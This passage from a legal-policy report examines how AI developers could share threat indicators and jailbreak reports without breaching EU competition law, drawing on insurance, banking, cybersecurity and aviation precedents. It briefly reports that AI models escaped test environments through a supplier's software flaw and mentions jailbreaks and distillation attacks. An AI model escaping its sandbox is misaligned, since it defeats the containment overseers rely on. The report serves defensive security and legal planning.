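The leading AI developers would have trouble meeting the condition on concentration. The Court treated the Spanish market as fragmented because the Supreme Court had described it that way, whereas only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. A pool among those companies cannot rely on the Court's general assurance, and its effects would need to be properly examined. But the Court worried about concentrated markets because some types of data might reveal rivals' market position and strategy. That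 danger is small, even among five firms, if members see only an address, a type of misuse and a date.

The anonymity condition is also hard to meet in such a small pool, but if reports leave out the product and the number of accounts, anyone who correctly guesses who reported an attack learns little.

The European Court of Justice also accepted that some borrowers could pay more or get no credit, but held that the exemption in Article 101(3) depends on the overall effect on consumers. Under Spanish law, borrowers could check their entries and have mistakes corrected or deleted. The Court left the sensitivity of personal data to data protection law. An AI pool also needs a correction procedure for customers whom a member has listed by mistake.

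### *Insurance Ireland*: a pool that kept competitors out

In *Asnef-Equifax*, open access was a condition of approval. The European Commission brought a case against Insurance Ireland, the association of Irish insurers, whose claims database, Insurance Link, lacked open access. The database's stated purpose was fraud detection, according to a parliamentary answer published by the Oireachtas (2022), Ireland's parliament. But *Antitrust*, the Commission's press release on the case, explains that the data also helped insurers assess customers' risk and price motor policies, which made access a commercial advantage.

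Reuters' *EU antitrust enforcers accept Irish insurers group's concessions* (2022) reports that the association covered over 90% of the Irish motor insurance market. According to the Horizontal Guidelines, the participants in the exchange accounted for 98%. An insurer without access therefore lacked information that nearly all its competitors had.

The European Commission's *Komunikat Komisji opublikowany na podstawie art. 27 ust. 4 rozporządzenia Rady* (2022), a notice in the EU's Official Journal, gives the fullest account of the objections. The Commission opened proceedings in May 2019 and set out its preliminary view in June 2021. It objected that the association had tied access to membership since at least 2009, that its membership criteria were unclear and discriminatory, and that it had handled applications arbitrarily and with long delays. It also objected that the association had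 for certain periods excluded whole categories of firms, including insurers that served Irish customers from other EU countries. Some applicants could see the database but got the function for requesting further details of a claim late or never.

The Commission considered that this raised the excluded firms' costs and worsened their service and prices. Margrethe Vestager, then the commissioner for competition, said it had made entering the market competitively "very difficult, if not impossible", according to Business Post's *Insurance probe finds lobby group made it ‘difficult, if not impossible’*. The exclusion of foreign insurers was particularly awkward because Article 9 of a 2008 EU directive had already addressed a similar problem in lending, by requiring countries to give lenders from other member states non-discriminatory access to credit databases.

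Insurance Ireland disagreed with the Commission's assessment but offered to change its rules. In June 2022 the Commission made the offer legally binding for ten years, with a monitoring trustee overseeing compliance. If the association breaks its commitments, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without having to prove an infringement of competition law, as Digital Policy Alert's *Accepted commitments by Insurance Ireland regarding access conditions to data pooling system* notes.

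The main change separated access to Insurance Link from membership of Insurance Ireland. The terms first offered would open Insurance Link to any insurer that did business in Ireland or showed that it intended to, and to agents that wrote policies or handled claims for an insurer. An independent officer would decide each application within 20 working days. The association's board would review every refusal and could overturn it, but could not block an admission. A rejected applicant could then appeal to a committee of five people nominated by outside bodies, including the finance ministry and an association of small businesses. The European Commission also lists two membership rules that Insurance Ireland would abolish, which required applicants to have been in business for at least a year and associate members to have the backing of an existing full member. After a market consultation, the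 association added detail about the officer's role and about monitoring.

The Insurance Link case ended without a finding of infringement, so no court has tested the Commission's objections. They still suggest that a data pool could raise concerns under Article 101 even if its indicators reveal nothing about the developers that supplied them. The claims in that case described accidents and claimants, much as indicators describe attackers, and the Commission objected because competitors could not see them. Indicators can likewise be valuable enough to put a developer without them at a disadvantage.

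The European Commission had little concern for outsiders in its counterfeiting example, because companies not directly affected by the counterfeiting lost nothing by staying out of the exchange. That reasoning is weaker for AI, since an attacker whom the members have blocked may move to a developer outside the pool. But old indicators lose value much faster than old insurance claims, so a developer that joins late can catch up within a day by downloading the current list, although this does not undo any attacks it suffered before joining.

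### The medicine-shortage example

Section 6.4 of the Horizontal Guidelines gives an example of a data pool meant to address an urgent problem. Several producers of essential medical products face frequent shortages, so their association proposes to collect data on demand, supply, production capacity and stocks, and to share the results privately with its members.

The Commission considers that the association's data exchange has a pro-competitive purpose and in principle does not restrict competition by object. The exchange could still restrict competition by effect, because the data is commercially sensitive and producers outside the association may be at a disadvantage. The Commission therefore suggests several precautions, most of which an AI threat pool could adapt.

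| Medicine producers | AI threat pool |
|---|---|
| An outside consultancy receives the sensitive data, combines it in a model and returns aggregated results | A trustee receives the full reports and returns individual indicators without the commercial details. It aggregates the statistics |
| Each producer signs a confidentiality agreement | Each developer signs one that covers contributors' identities and members' searches |
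| Producers exchange further sensitive data only if this is absolutely necessary, and only what is indispensable | A developer that wants more than the standard entry explains why it cannot defend itself without it |
| Producers document their exchanges and avoid discussing prices | The trustee keeps a log, and members do not discuss prices, launches or how strict their models should be |
| The project ends when shortages are no longer an urgent threat | Any exchange of additional sensitive data has an end date |
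| Every manufacturer of the product can take part, whether or not it belongs to the association | Every developer exposed to the attacks can apply, whether or not it belongs to an industry body |

The example is encouraging because stocks and production capacity reveal far more about a company's business than an attacker's address does. If producers can lawfully pool such data with the right precautions, developers should find it easier to justify pooling indicators. The comparison doesn't extend to everything in an incident report. For example, sharing a rival's launch date could not be justified as a way to relieve a shortage.

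The time limit is difficult to apply to AI threat data because medicine shortages end, whereas attacks on AI models probably won't. Closing a pool of threat indicators after six months would only help attackers, and there is little reason to close it if the indicators aren't commercially sensitive. Developers could keep that pool open permanently and apply the time limit to any other data they share.

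If criminals are exploiting a flaw in software that several developers use to run their models, the developers may briefly need to know which of their systems depend on each other and still contain the flaw. They would normally keep this information secret, so the trustee could open a separate channel for named engineers and close it after 14 days, unless someone records why the threat still requires it. Members would also do well to review the permanent pool every year and delete fields nobody has used for defence.

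### Fees, contributions and refusals

A pool may charge for access, but the Commission requires the fee to be fair, transparent and non-discriminatory. Insurance Ireland, for example, offered to match total fees to the actual cost of running its system, charge each user according to use, and charge newcomers a single joining fee to cover the cost of connecting them. An AI pool should avoid charging for each search, because a start-up might then check fewer suspicious accounts to save money. Annual fees based on broad bands of use would be better.

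Liability can cost users as much as the fee. Insurance Ireland's *InsuranceLink Terms of Access Agreement* (2022), which formed part of the commitments, requires users to cover, without limit, the association's losses from their breaches or from the data they submit. It caps the association's own liability for ordinary direct loss at €10,000. A large insurer can probably accept those terms, but a small AI developer might reasonably refuse to join.

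A pool may also require contributions, so that a developer can't use its rivals' work while withholding its own findings. Insurance Ireland requires users to report every claim when it is made, and can suspend those that don't. Its independent auditors may inspect a user's records once every six months, with seven business days' notice.

That duty would have to change to work for AI. An insurer knows when someone makes a claim, but a developer may never notice an attack, as the test break-ins of 2026 showed. A minimum number of contributions would be worse, because it would exclude small developers that have suffered few attacks and tempt others to submit weak evidence. Members should instead have to submit every indicator they have confirmed, within a fixed time, even if they find only two a year.

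The Guidelines do not address refusals on security grounds. The best reading is that a pool may refuse an applicant that cannot protect the data, because this follows from the pool's purpose. Its security requirements must still be objective, public and the same for founding members. They must also be fair in practice, since the condition in *Asnef-Equifax* covers discrimination "in law or in fact". For example, requiring a certificate that costs €300,000 would treat all applicants equally on paper, but a start-up with 15 employees could not meet the requirement.

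Admission is especially hard to decide when members accuse the applicant of distilling their models. The applicant may face the same jailbreaks as everyone else, and its rivals have a commercial reason to want it excluded. The pool could withhold the indicators that members use to detect distillation, because they would show the applicant how to avoid being caught. Rivals' suspicions alone would not justify excluding it altogether. An independent officer should examine the evidence under a published rule on serious misuse of other companies' services, and apply the same rule to existing members.

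### Narrow or open membership

Security staff have good reasons to prefer a small group. Every new member is another place from which the data can leak, and a criminal group could set up a company to apply for membership. If each member had an independent 2% chance of a leak in any year, a pool of six would have about an 11% chance of at least one leak that year, and a pool of 60 about a 70% chance. Members who do not know each other may also hold back their most useful findings, which would make the pool less effective at protecting them.

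Narrow membership leaves small developers without warnings, which harms their customers. It also weakens large developers' defences, because attackers can work on an unprotected model and use the results against anyone. A narrow pool becomes harder to justify legally as it becomes more useful, because exclusion then puts outsiders at a greater disadvantage.

How much a leak matters depends on the data. If a list of blocked addresses leaks, the attackers learn that they need new ones, which they would soon have found out anyway. A leaked collection of working jailbreaks is a set of instructions for new attacks. A pool can therefore admit developers widely to the indicators and impose stricter security requirements for the jailbreaks. Draft admission rules might read as follows:

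1. **Eligibility.** Any company may apply if it offers an AI model to customers in the EU, hosts one for them, or can show that it is about to. A security contractor may apply on behalf of such a company. Applicants do not need a minimum size, a trading record, a sponsor, or membership of the Frontier Model Forum or any other association.
2. **Use.** Members may use the data only to detect, block and investigate attacks and to repair weaknesses. They may not use it for pricing or to find customers, and they may not resell it.
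3. **Basic access.** A member receives all indicators if it names the employees who will use them, protects their accounts with two-step login and agrees to report any leak within 24 hours.
4. **Jailbreak access.** A member also receives working jailbreaks if it stores them on a separate system and passes an outside security test. The pool pays for a small developer's first test from general fees.
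5. **Contributions.** Members submit confirmed indicators within three working days, with no minimum number.
6. **Fees.** Total fees cover the pool's costs. Each member pays according to a published band of use.
7. **Decisions.** An independent officer decides within 20 working days and gives written reasons for a refusal. The applicant can appeal to a panel that the members do not appoint.
8. **Suspension.** The trustee may suspend a member immediately after a suspected leak, but the panel must review the suspension within ten working days.

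The pool must be careful about restricting jailbreaks more tightly than indicators, because Insurance Ireland faced an antitrust case partly for giving some applicants incomplete access. Only the danger of the material can justify the difference, and any member that passes the test should get the jailbreaks promptly. Developers that cannot pass should still receive a description of each attack method and advice on how to detect it.

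The officer should check who owns and controls each applicant. The officer could also consider a recommendation from an existing member, but requiring one would give members a veto over their own competitors. These rules would disappoint security engineers who trust newcomers only when a colleague vouches for them, but ownership checks are a better way to uncover a criminal group's shell company.

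Even a decision within 20 working days comes too late for a developer under attack today. The trustee should therefore be allowed to warn any company it believes is a target, including one that has never applied or that the pool has rejected. The warning can include only the relevant indicators and a short description of how to stop the attack, so a small developer can protect its customers without access to the rest of the pool.

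## What cybersecurity information-sharing bodies show

Banks have run something close to a threat pool for more than 25 years through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which FS-ISAC's *Who we are* describes as a member-driven non-profit. An ISAC is a body through which firms in one sector exchange security information, and other sectors, such as electricity and aviation, have their own. Many ISAC members compete with each other, so their lawyers have had to consider the question AI developers now face, which is how competitors can lawfully share such information. Most of the official answers come from the United States, but two recent EU laws encourage firms to set up these exchanges.

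### How FS-ISAC works

FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules* reserve full membership for regulated financial firms and their trade associations, and FS-ISAC vets each applicant. Security vendors can join on narrower terms, without access to the main alert platform or the members' chat. American banks and credit unions with assets under $1 billion can choose to receive only critical warnings. Regulators cannot use the channels, except for authorised staff who need the information, for instance to protect the regulators' own systems. Limiting supervisors' access probably makes banks more willing to describe their mistakes.

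Suppose a member discovers that criminals are sending its staff emails with a malicious attachment. Its report goes through several steps:

1. An employee submits the report and labels it to show how far others may pass it on.
2. Software checks that the sender belongs to a member, extracts the indicators, and compares them with earlier reports and outside databases.
3. FS-ISAC's analysts assess the submission and prepare an alert.
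4. The alert goes to the relevant groups of members, for example those in one region. It does not name the bank that sent the report unless the bank has agreed.
5. Members with an automated feed receive the indicators directly on their own security systems.

FS-ISAC also has links with government bodies, including Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, but gives them members' information only with the sender's explicit permission.

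FS-ISAC therefore does much of a trustee's work, and it shares individual indicators rather than totals. This makes it a useful practical precedent for an AI threat pool, though not a ruling on Article 101.

#### Handling labels

The labels come from the Traffic Light Protocol, a scheme that security teams use worldwide. FS-ISAC applies it as follows:

| Label | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
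| RED | Only the recipients the sender has specified |
| AMBER | Staff in the recipient's own organisation who need it, and service providers with a contractual duty of confidentiality |
| GREEN | Other members, peers and trusted partners, but not through public channels |
| WHITE | Anyone |

Information without a label counts as AMBER. Firms that leave FS-ISAC must still respect the labels on what they received as members.

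An AI exchange could adopt the scheme unchanged, but the labels would not solve the competition problem because they limit how far information travels, whatever its commercial content. If a developer marks a launch date RED and sends it to three rivals, the label bars them from telling customers or the press, but the rivals still learn a date they should not know. AMBER limits information to staff who need it to act, but it does not specifically exclude people who set prices or plan products, so it cannot replace a clean team. An AI exchange would need a separate check for commercial content before anyone chooses a label.

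#### Competition rules for members

FS-ISAC's competition rules prohibit members from discussing competitively sensitive information, such as sales, pricing and plans, about their own firm, other firms or their suppliers. Nobody may use an FS-ISAC forum to recommend that members jointly adopt or boycott a product. Each member must decide for itself how information shared there affects what it buys. The board reviews any breach and can end the firm's membership.

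These rules apply to FS-ISAC's twice-monthly regional threat calls, its special crisis calls and its chat platform. The chat platform looks like the riskiest channel because it is open to all users at a member firm, not only threat-intelligence staff, and they can discuss many subjects besides attacks. The Portuguese banking case showed what casual messages between competitors can contain. FS-ISAC lets a firm request copies of everything its employees have posted, which helps its lawyers look for problems. AI developers would be wise to copy that rule but limit the chat to named security staff.

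Anonymity also has a commercial purpose. FS-ISAC's *CERES Operating Rules*, which cover a separate forum for central banks and supervisors, list "faith that submissions will pose no competitive threat" as one of the cornerstones of sharing. That assurance matters more for commercial banks, which compete with each other and have good reason to worry about how rivals might use news of a break-in.

### The letters of 2000 and 2014

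The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit, asked the US Justice Department in 2000 whether energy companies could exchange information about cyber threats. It used the Department's business review procedure, under which firms describe a plan and the Department tells them whether it currently intends to challenge the plan.

EPRI proposed to exchange two main types of information. The first was good practice, such as how to test a network for weaknesses or restore essential services after an attack. The second was weaknesses companies had found in particular products they used, along with test results and possible repairs. The manufacturers would also receive this second type of information. EPRI added that participants might eventually report and analyse attacks in real time.

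It also offered several assurances. All the information would relate directly to physical or cyber security. Participants would not discuss equipment prices or exchange company-specific information about their own prices, capacity or future plans. Nobody would recommend for or against a supplier's products, and each company would make its own purchasing decisions. Any firm directly involved in producing or delivering energy could join on non-discriminatory terms.

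The Department of Justice (2000) replied that it was not inclined to take action. It thought the bans on discussing prices, purchasing and future product innovation should be enough to avoid any threat to competition. It added that cheaper security might even help competition if consumers benefited from the savings. The Department reserved the right to act if the exchange proved anti-competitive in practice.

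Several of FS-ISAC's current competition rules match EPRI's assurances almost word for word, including the rule that each member decides alone how the information affects its purchasing. A developer drafting rules for an AI exchange could reasonably start from the same text.

#### The 2014 policy statement

Even after the EPRI letter, some companies hesitated to share threat data because their advisers had warned them about antitrust law. In April 2014 the two federal competition agencies, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, responded with a joint *Antitrust Policy Statement on Sharing of Cybersecurity Information*, which says that antitrust law is not, and should not be, a "roadblock" to legitimate sharing.

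The agencies said they would typically assess such an exchange under the rule of reason, an American test of an agreement's overall effect on competition. They would look first at the exchange's purpose, which is nearly always to protect networks, and then at the nature of the information. A threat signature, a string of data that identifies a particular piece of malicious software, is very different from a price or a business plan. Finally, they would ask whether the exchange was likely to raise prices or reduce output, quality, service or innovation, which they thought unlikely for data of this kind.

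The agencies concluded that properly designed sharing of threat information should not raise antitrust concerns, but called the analysis "intensely fact-driven". They also cited letters from 1998 in which the Justice Department let companies exchange methods for fixing the Year 2000 problem, where older software could misread the date. In one letter, the department warned that it would be concerned if companies used the programme as a guise for exchanging prices or agreeing not to deal with certain suppliers.

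#### TruSTAR

In October 2014 the Justice Department applied the statement to a commercial platform. CyberPoint, a security company, wanted to offer TruSTAR, a service on which members from different industries could report incidents with complete anonymity. The reports would cover current attackers, their targets, the context of an attack and ways to repair the damage. Members could also discuss attacks anonymously in a forum. Before taking part, each member would have to agree not to share competitively sensitive information.

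The Department of Justice decided not to challenge TruSTAR's plan because it was unlikely to help members coordinate prices or other competitive behaviour. The decision extended the American position because TruSTAR was built around detailed reports of current incidents, while EPRI had mentioned real-time attack reports only as a later possibility.

Complete anonymity is less attractive for an exchange among a few AI developers. If the operator can't tell which member posted a rival's launch date, it can't object to or suspend that member. A trustee that knows the sender but hides the name from recipients gives most of the same protection and can still enforce the rules.

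A developer cannot infer from these American documents how the European Commission would decide. The US rule of reason considers harm and benefits together, whereas under Article 101, once an authority has shown that an exchange restricts competition, the firms have to prove that it meets all four conditions for an exemption. The two systems are closer in how they treat the data itself. For much the same reason, a network address is unlikely to be competitively sensitive under US law or commercially sensitive under EU law.

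### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The 2014 statement described how two federal agencies intended to enforce the law. As Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out, such a statement cannot protect companies from private lawsuits or state-law claims. Congress dealt with part of that problem in December 2015 by passing the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act. Under the Act, private firms do not violate federal antitrust law when, for cybersecurity purposes, they exchange information about cyber threats and defences or help each other deal with those threats.

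The Act does not permit price-fixing, dividing up markets or boycotts. It also does not permit exchanges of prices, costs, customer lists or information about future competitive planning, so Firm A could not rely on the Act to tell rivals that Model 5 will launch in April, even if the news was part of a genuine attack report.

Just Security suggests that the Act may have made the boundaries of antitrust law much clearer without moving them far. Its authors helped to develop a 2026 bill that would give similar protection to AI companies, so they have an interest in the argument. Their reading still fits the history, because the agencies had already said in 2014 that this kind of sharing should be lawful.

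The Act fits AI only partly. Congress wrote it for attacks on information systems, so it covers an attacker who breaks into a developer's servers. A user who tricks a chatbot into explaining how to make a nerve agent misuses the system but does not attack a network in the ordinary sense. Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a membership organisation for companies that share threat intelligence. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he said one could make a good argument that the existing definitions cover much of what AI needs. He would still like Congress to update them and add distillation attacks.

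#### Expiry and extensions

Congress gave the Act a ten-year life and has struggled to renew it:

- On 30 September 2025 the Act expired.
- On 12 November 2025 Congress revived it until 30 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025).
- On 3 February 2026 President Trump signed an extension to 30 September 2026. It applied retroactively from the original expiry, as *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026) explains.
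- In September 2026 a temporary funding bill moved the expiry date to 11 December, as DiMolfetta (2026), in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, reported.

*Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026) reports that, at the start of November, the House version of the annual defence bill included a ten-year renewal of the law but the Senate version did not. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will support a long renewal only if Congress also restricts the government's contacts with social media companies over users' speech. The dispute therefore has little to do with competition or threat data.

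Renewing the Act would not change a developer's position in the EU, because the Act removes liability under American antitrust law and Congress cannot grant an exemption from Article 101.

### NIS2 and DORA

The EU's main cybersecurity law, the NIS2 Directive of 2022, covers sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. Article 29 requires EU governments to ensure that firms in these sectors can voluntarily exchange cybersecurity information, including information on threats, near misses, vulnerabilities, attack techniques, indicators of compromise and how to configure security tools. The exchange must improve cybersecurity and aim to prevent, detect or respond to incidents or limit the damage they cause.

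Firms are to share information through arrangements that take account of how sensitive it may be. Governments must help set up these arrangements, and firms must notify the competent authority when they join or leave one. Article 29 does not mention competition law, but the directive's recitals, which explain its purpose, say that the arrangements should comply with EU competition rules.

NIS2 covers cloud providers, including parts of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but it does not list AI model development as a separate sector. A developer outside the listed sectors can still take part in information sharing, because Article 29 extends to other firms "where relevant".

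The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) is the equivalent regulation for finance and has applied since January 2025. Article 45 allows banks, insurers and other financial firms to exchange threat information within "trusted communities" to strengthen their defences. This information includes indicators of compromise, attack techniques, alerts and configuration tools. Unlike Article 29 of NIS2, Article 45 does not expressly mention near misses or vulnerabilities.

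DORA's article on information sharing requires an exchange to have rules of conduct that fully respect business confidentiality, data protection and "guidelines on competition policy". Members must also define the conditions for joining and, where appropriate, how public authorities and technology suppliers take part. In practice, a group of banks has to write competition rules before it starts sharing, much as FS-ISAC has done.

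Established firms could take the phrase "trusted communities" as a reason to admit only companies they already know. They would still need to avoid foreclosing competitors, and the Insurance Ireland case suggests that they should have clear, objective admission rules.

### Why official encouragement is not enough

Both EU laws encourage sharing, but neither exempts it from Article 101. Under the Horizontal Guidelines, anti-competitive conduct is exempt only if national law compels it or leaves no room for competition.

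Companies cannot rely on NIS2 or DORA for that defence because both make sharing voluntary, so a company that gives rivals commercially sensitive information has chosen to do so. Article 29 of NIS2 requires governments to enable and assist the exchanges, but firms decide whether to join. Under DORA, financial firms "may" exchange information.

In its *French Beef* decision of 2003, the European Commission fined farming and slaughterhouse federations for agreeing minimum cattle prices during the mad cow disease crisis, even though France's agriculture minister had pressed them to make a deal. The minister's pressure helped the federations get lower fines but did not make the agreement lawful.

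Notifying an authority does not help much either. Under NIS2 and DORA, a firm notifies a cybersecurity or financial regulator, not a competition authority, and reports only that it has joined an information-sharing arrangement. The regulator may never see what the members exchange, so its silence is not approval under Article 101.

Official support is still some evidence of an exchange's purpose and legal context. Developers who share indicators of the kind listed in Article 29 can point to an EU law that treats such sharing as useful. The argument gets weaker the less the shared information resembles what is on that list, and it would not cover information about a planned launch.

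The reasoning in the EPRI letter is similar. A 1998 presidential directive had required the US Department of Energy to coordinate the industry's efforts against cyber threats, and a presidential commission had recommended sharing information. The Justice Department noted this support but based its decision on what the companies would exchange and what they had promised to leave out.

### Whether legal protection increased sharing

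Supporters of the 2015 Act argue that it made companies more willing to share. In a letter to Congress reported by Starks, 35 business groups wrote that the speed of sharing depends on the legal certainty the Act provides. Their argument is plausible, but the best available figures do not show a clear effect.

They come from Automated Indicator Sharing, a free programme through which the US government and companies exchange indicators by machine. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), set it up in 2016 under the new law. The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives these totals, which include defensive measures as well as indicators:

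| Year | Participants | Items shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 188 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 252 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 268 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The early growth is what the Act's supporters would expect, but the volume then fell by 93% in two years and later rose almost tenfold. The Act's legal protection cannot explain these swings, because it was in force throughout.

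The volume of data shared can depend on a few large contributors. One federal participant that had shared about 9 million items stopped in 2022. The Record reports that it stopped because of unspecified security concerns. The recovery in 2024 came mainly from a single private cybersecurity platform, which joined in March and supplied 89% of the items in the collection open to all participants and 83% of those in the federal one. The DHS Office of Inspector General warned that relying so heavily on one partner could make the programme's results inconsistent.

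The number of participants fell by 65% between 2020 and 2024, which the inspector general linked to inadequate outreach. The programme had struggled to recruit companies even while it was growing. In 2017 industry witnesses told a House panel that private participation remained limited because sharing was slow and indicators lacked context, according to Defense Daily's *Industry Reps Say DHS Can Improve Quality, Timeliness Of Cyber Threat Information*. Only ten of the 135 participants the inspector general approached gave feedback. They found the programme useful, but those who no longer did had less reason to reply.

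These figures cover only one government programme. They exclude what companies tell each other directly or through ISACs, which is the sharing the Act's antitrust clause protects. They also do not show what would have happened without the Act, and some companies might never have joined.

The protection lapsed for six weeks in late 2025, which offers a rough test of that possibility. In *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (Alger, 2026), Denis Calderone of the security firm Suzu Labs says that some organisations stopped their sharing programmes until the protection returned. But Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term renewal. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organisations from starting to share or from sharing more.

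Both accounts could be accurate. A company with years of experience in an exchange knows what it may send, and the other members expect it to continue. A newcomer first has to persuade its lawyers, who can easily say no when the law might expire in a few weeks. But neither man gave figures, and the Act also protects firms from other kinds of liability, so a pause does not prove that antitrust law was the reason.

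The history of FS-ISAC is stronger evidence that banks can exchange indicators on a large scale without an antitrust exemption. It had operated for about 16 years before Congress passed the Act. It also holds twice-monthly calls for members in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, although EU law has no equivalent of the Act's antitrust clause. An exemption might still lead more firms to join, or allow their engineers to share without asking a lawyer each time.

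The inspector general's findings also suggest that an AI exchange with six members could lose most of its data if one of them left. It would be better to judge how well the exchange works by recording how often a warning led another developer to block an attacker or repair a fault, and how long that took. A count of indicators would reveal less, because a single automated feed can add millions of entries of little use.

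### Where the comparison with AI holds

AI developers can follow ISAC practice most closely when they share information about attackers. Competitors can learn almost nothing about a bank's loans from a network address that criminals used to attack it, or about an AI developer's next model from an address used to attack the developer. Analysts can follow much the same procedures in both industries. They check the report, remove the sender's name and pass on the indicators quickly.

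The comparison also works for faults in products that developers buy from others. EPRI's members wanted to exchange information about weaknesses in other manufacturers' equipment and software. OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment through a flaw in Artifactory, another company's product, and the open internet route in Irregular's tests was partly a supplier's problem. A warning about either would closely resemble the exchange that the Justice Department accepted in 2000, provided it left out what the models had been able to do.

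The comparison with ISACs is less apt when the weakness is in a developer's own model. Customers seldom choose a bank for its email filter, and many households cannot choose which company's power lines serve them. AI developers do compete on their safeguards, so a jailbreak report describes a defect in a product that rivals compete with. Customers may also leave a bank after a serious data breach, so the difference is one of degree, but it is large enough that developers cannot rely on the ISACs' record alone.

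The Cyber Threat Alliance is a closer comparison than FS-ISAC. Its founders included Fortinet and Palo Alto Networks, which compete to sell protection against attacks but share intelligence that helps their products work. This suggests that rivals can cooperate on security even when security is what they sell. But the intelligence mainly concerns attackers. Members do not regularly exchange information about flaws in their own products, let alone about what their unreleased products can do.

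Repairs are a further difficulty. A bank that learns of a flaw in its firewall can install the manufacturer's patch. An AI developer often has to change its own filter or retrain its model, so a discussion of the repair can quickly turn to a future product. The ban on discussing future product innovation restricted EPRI's members little because they did not design the equipment, but the same ban would cover much of AI engineers' daily work.

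Leaving a company's name out of an alert protects its identity less when the industry has few companies. FS-ISAC has thousands of members, so an alert about an unnamed bank could concern any of them. An unnamed developer with an unreleased model that can break into networks might be one of five, and its rivals may well guess which.

An AI exchange could therefore adopt FS-ISAC's procedures for indicators and supplier faults with few changes. For jailbreaks that affect models already on sale, it could add a step to remove commercially sensitive details from reports. It would need its own procedure for dangerous abilities in unreleased models, because FS-ISAC asks members to report attacks, undisclosed vulnerabilities and lessons from past incidents, but does not ask banks to warn competitors about what their next products will be able to do.

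## How other industries pool accident, loss and abuse reports

Members of FS-ISAC mostly share information about attackers. Airlines, chemical companies and banks pool reports of their own mistakes and losses, which are closer to what an AI developer would have to write after a failed test. Technology companies use two other schemes to share signals about people who abuse their services. Direct competitors or their employees take part in all of these schemes, and the operators persuade them to contribute in different ways.

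### Pilots' reports to NASA

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountaintop. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

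The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, first tried to collect such reports itself. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the FAA's 1975 scheme received none in six months. The pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not be the recipient, presumably because it could suspend the licence of anyone who admitted a mistake. The union proposed that the reports go to NASA, which cannot punish pilots. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976, with FAA funding.

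Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report voluntarily. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens next:

1. Two analysts screen the report within five working days.
2. If it describes a hazard, such as a faulty navigation aid, they can send an anonymous alert to an organisation with the power to fix it.
3. An analyst may phone the reporter to clarify details.
4. NASA returns the part of the form that has the reporter's name on it, removes other identifying details and destroys the original.
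5. The edited account may go into a public database.

NASA (2017) says it removes the identities of companies as well as people. In 2023, one alert concerned confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, which agreed to enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge.

Reporting can also protect pilots from penalties. The FAA will not fine them or suspend their licences for a violation if it was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and did not reveal a lack of competence. They must also have had no violation in the previous five years and have sent NASA a report within ten days. A pilot who strays into the wrong airspace therefore has a reason to report it at once, even without knowing whether anyone else noticed.

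NASA has received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts. In February 2026, it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts.

The reports are much better for identifying hazards than for measuring them. People choose what to report, so a rise in reports about one runway may mean that the runway has become more dangerous or that an airline has urged its pilots to write in. *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* cautions against statistical claims based only on how often a problem appears in the reports. NASA does not verify the reports, according to its *ASRS Database Online*, and less than 20% of them enter the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

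ASRS raises few questions under Article 101, because individuals send their reports to a government agency and no airline receives a named rival's data.

### Airlines' data at MITRE

Airlines contribute flight-recorder data and their employees' safety reports to Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), a programme the FAA and the industry launched in 2007. MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, holds the data. It removes names and combines each flight's records with other sources, such as radar tracking.

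According to ASIAS, each contributor continues to own its data, and no other participant can access it directly. In return, participants get studies of shared hazards, as well as benchmarks that compare their performance with an anonymous industry norm. An airline could learn, for example, that its crews approach runways too fast more often than average, without finding out which competitor does best.

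ASIAS is free to join for any organisation willing to share data. It began with seven airlines and now has over 220 operators, including helicopter and private operators. It probably helped that MITRE has no commercial interest in the data. In return for signing an agreement with MITRE, airlines were also among the first to receive its reports and benchmarks, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

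ASIAS is much slower than a threat feed. Air traffic officials at Denver adopted a new landing approach in 2022 to reduce the risk of collisions, after a decade of work on the problem. FAA's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Enhance Aviation Safety and Efficiency* (2026) says the old system could not take in and analyse data fast enough to keep pace with aviation. A new version, ASIAS 3.0, is meant to let participants work with the combined data in secure areas and produce their own benchmarks.

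Letting participants choose their own comparisons should make the data more useful, but it also creates a competition risk that fixed benchmarks largely avoid. A participant might select one route and one type of aircraft and get results that cover only a single rival's flights. The FAA says the data will stay anonymous, but the software would also need to block any query that covers too few airlines.

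Airlines worry about publicity as well as punishment. In October 2026 the FAA finalised an order that generally exempts safety information from freedom-of-information requests if companies volunteer it through USAST, the government-industry partnership that oversees ASIAS. The exemption does not cover possible crimes, deliberate falsification or reckless conduct, and the FAA may still publish anonymous or aggregated findings (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*).

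### Warnings that nobody acted on

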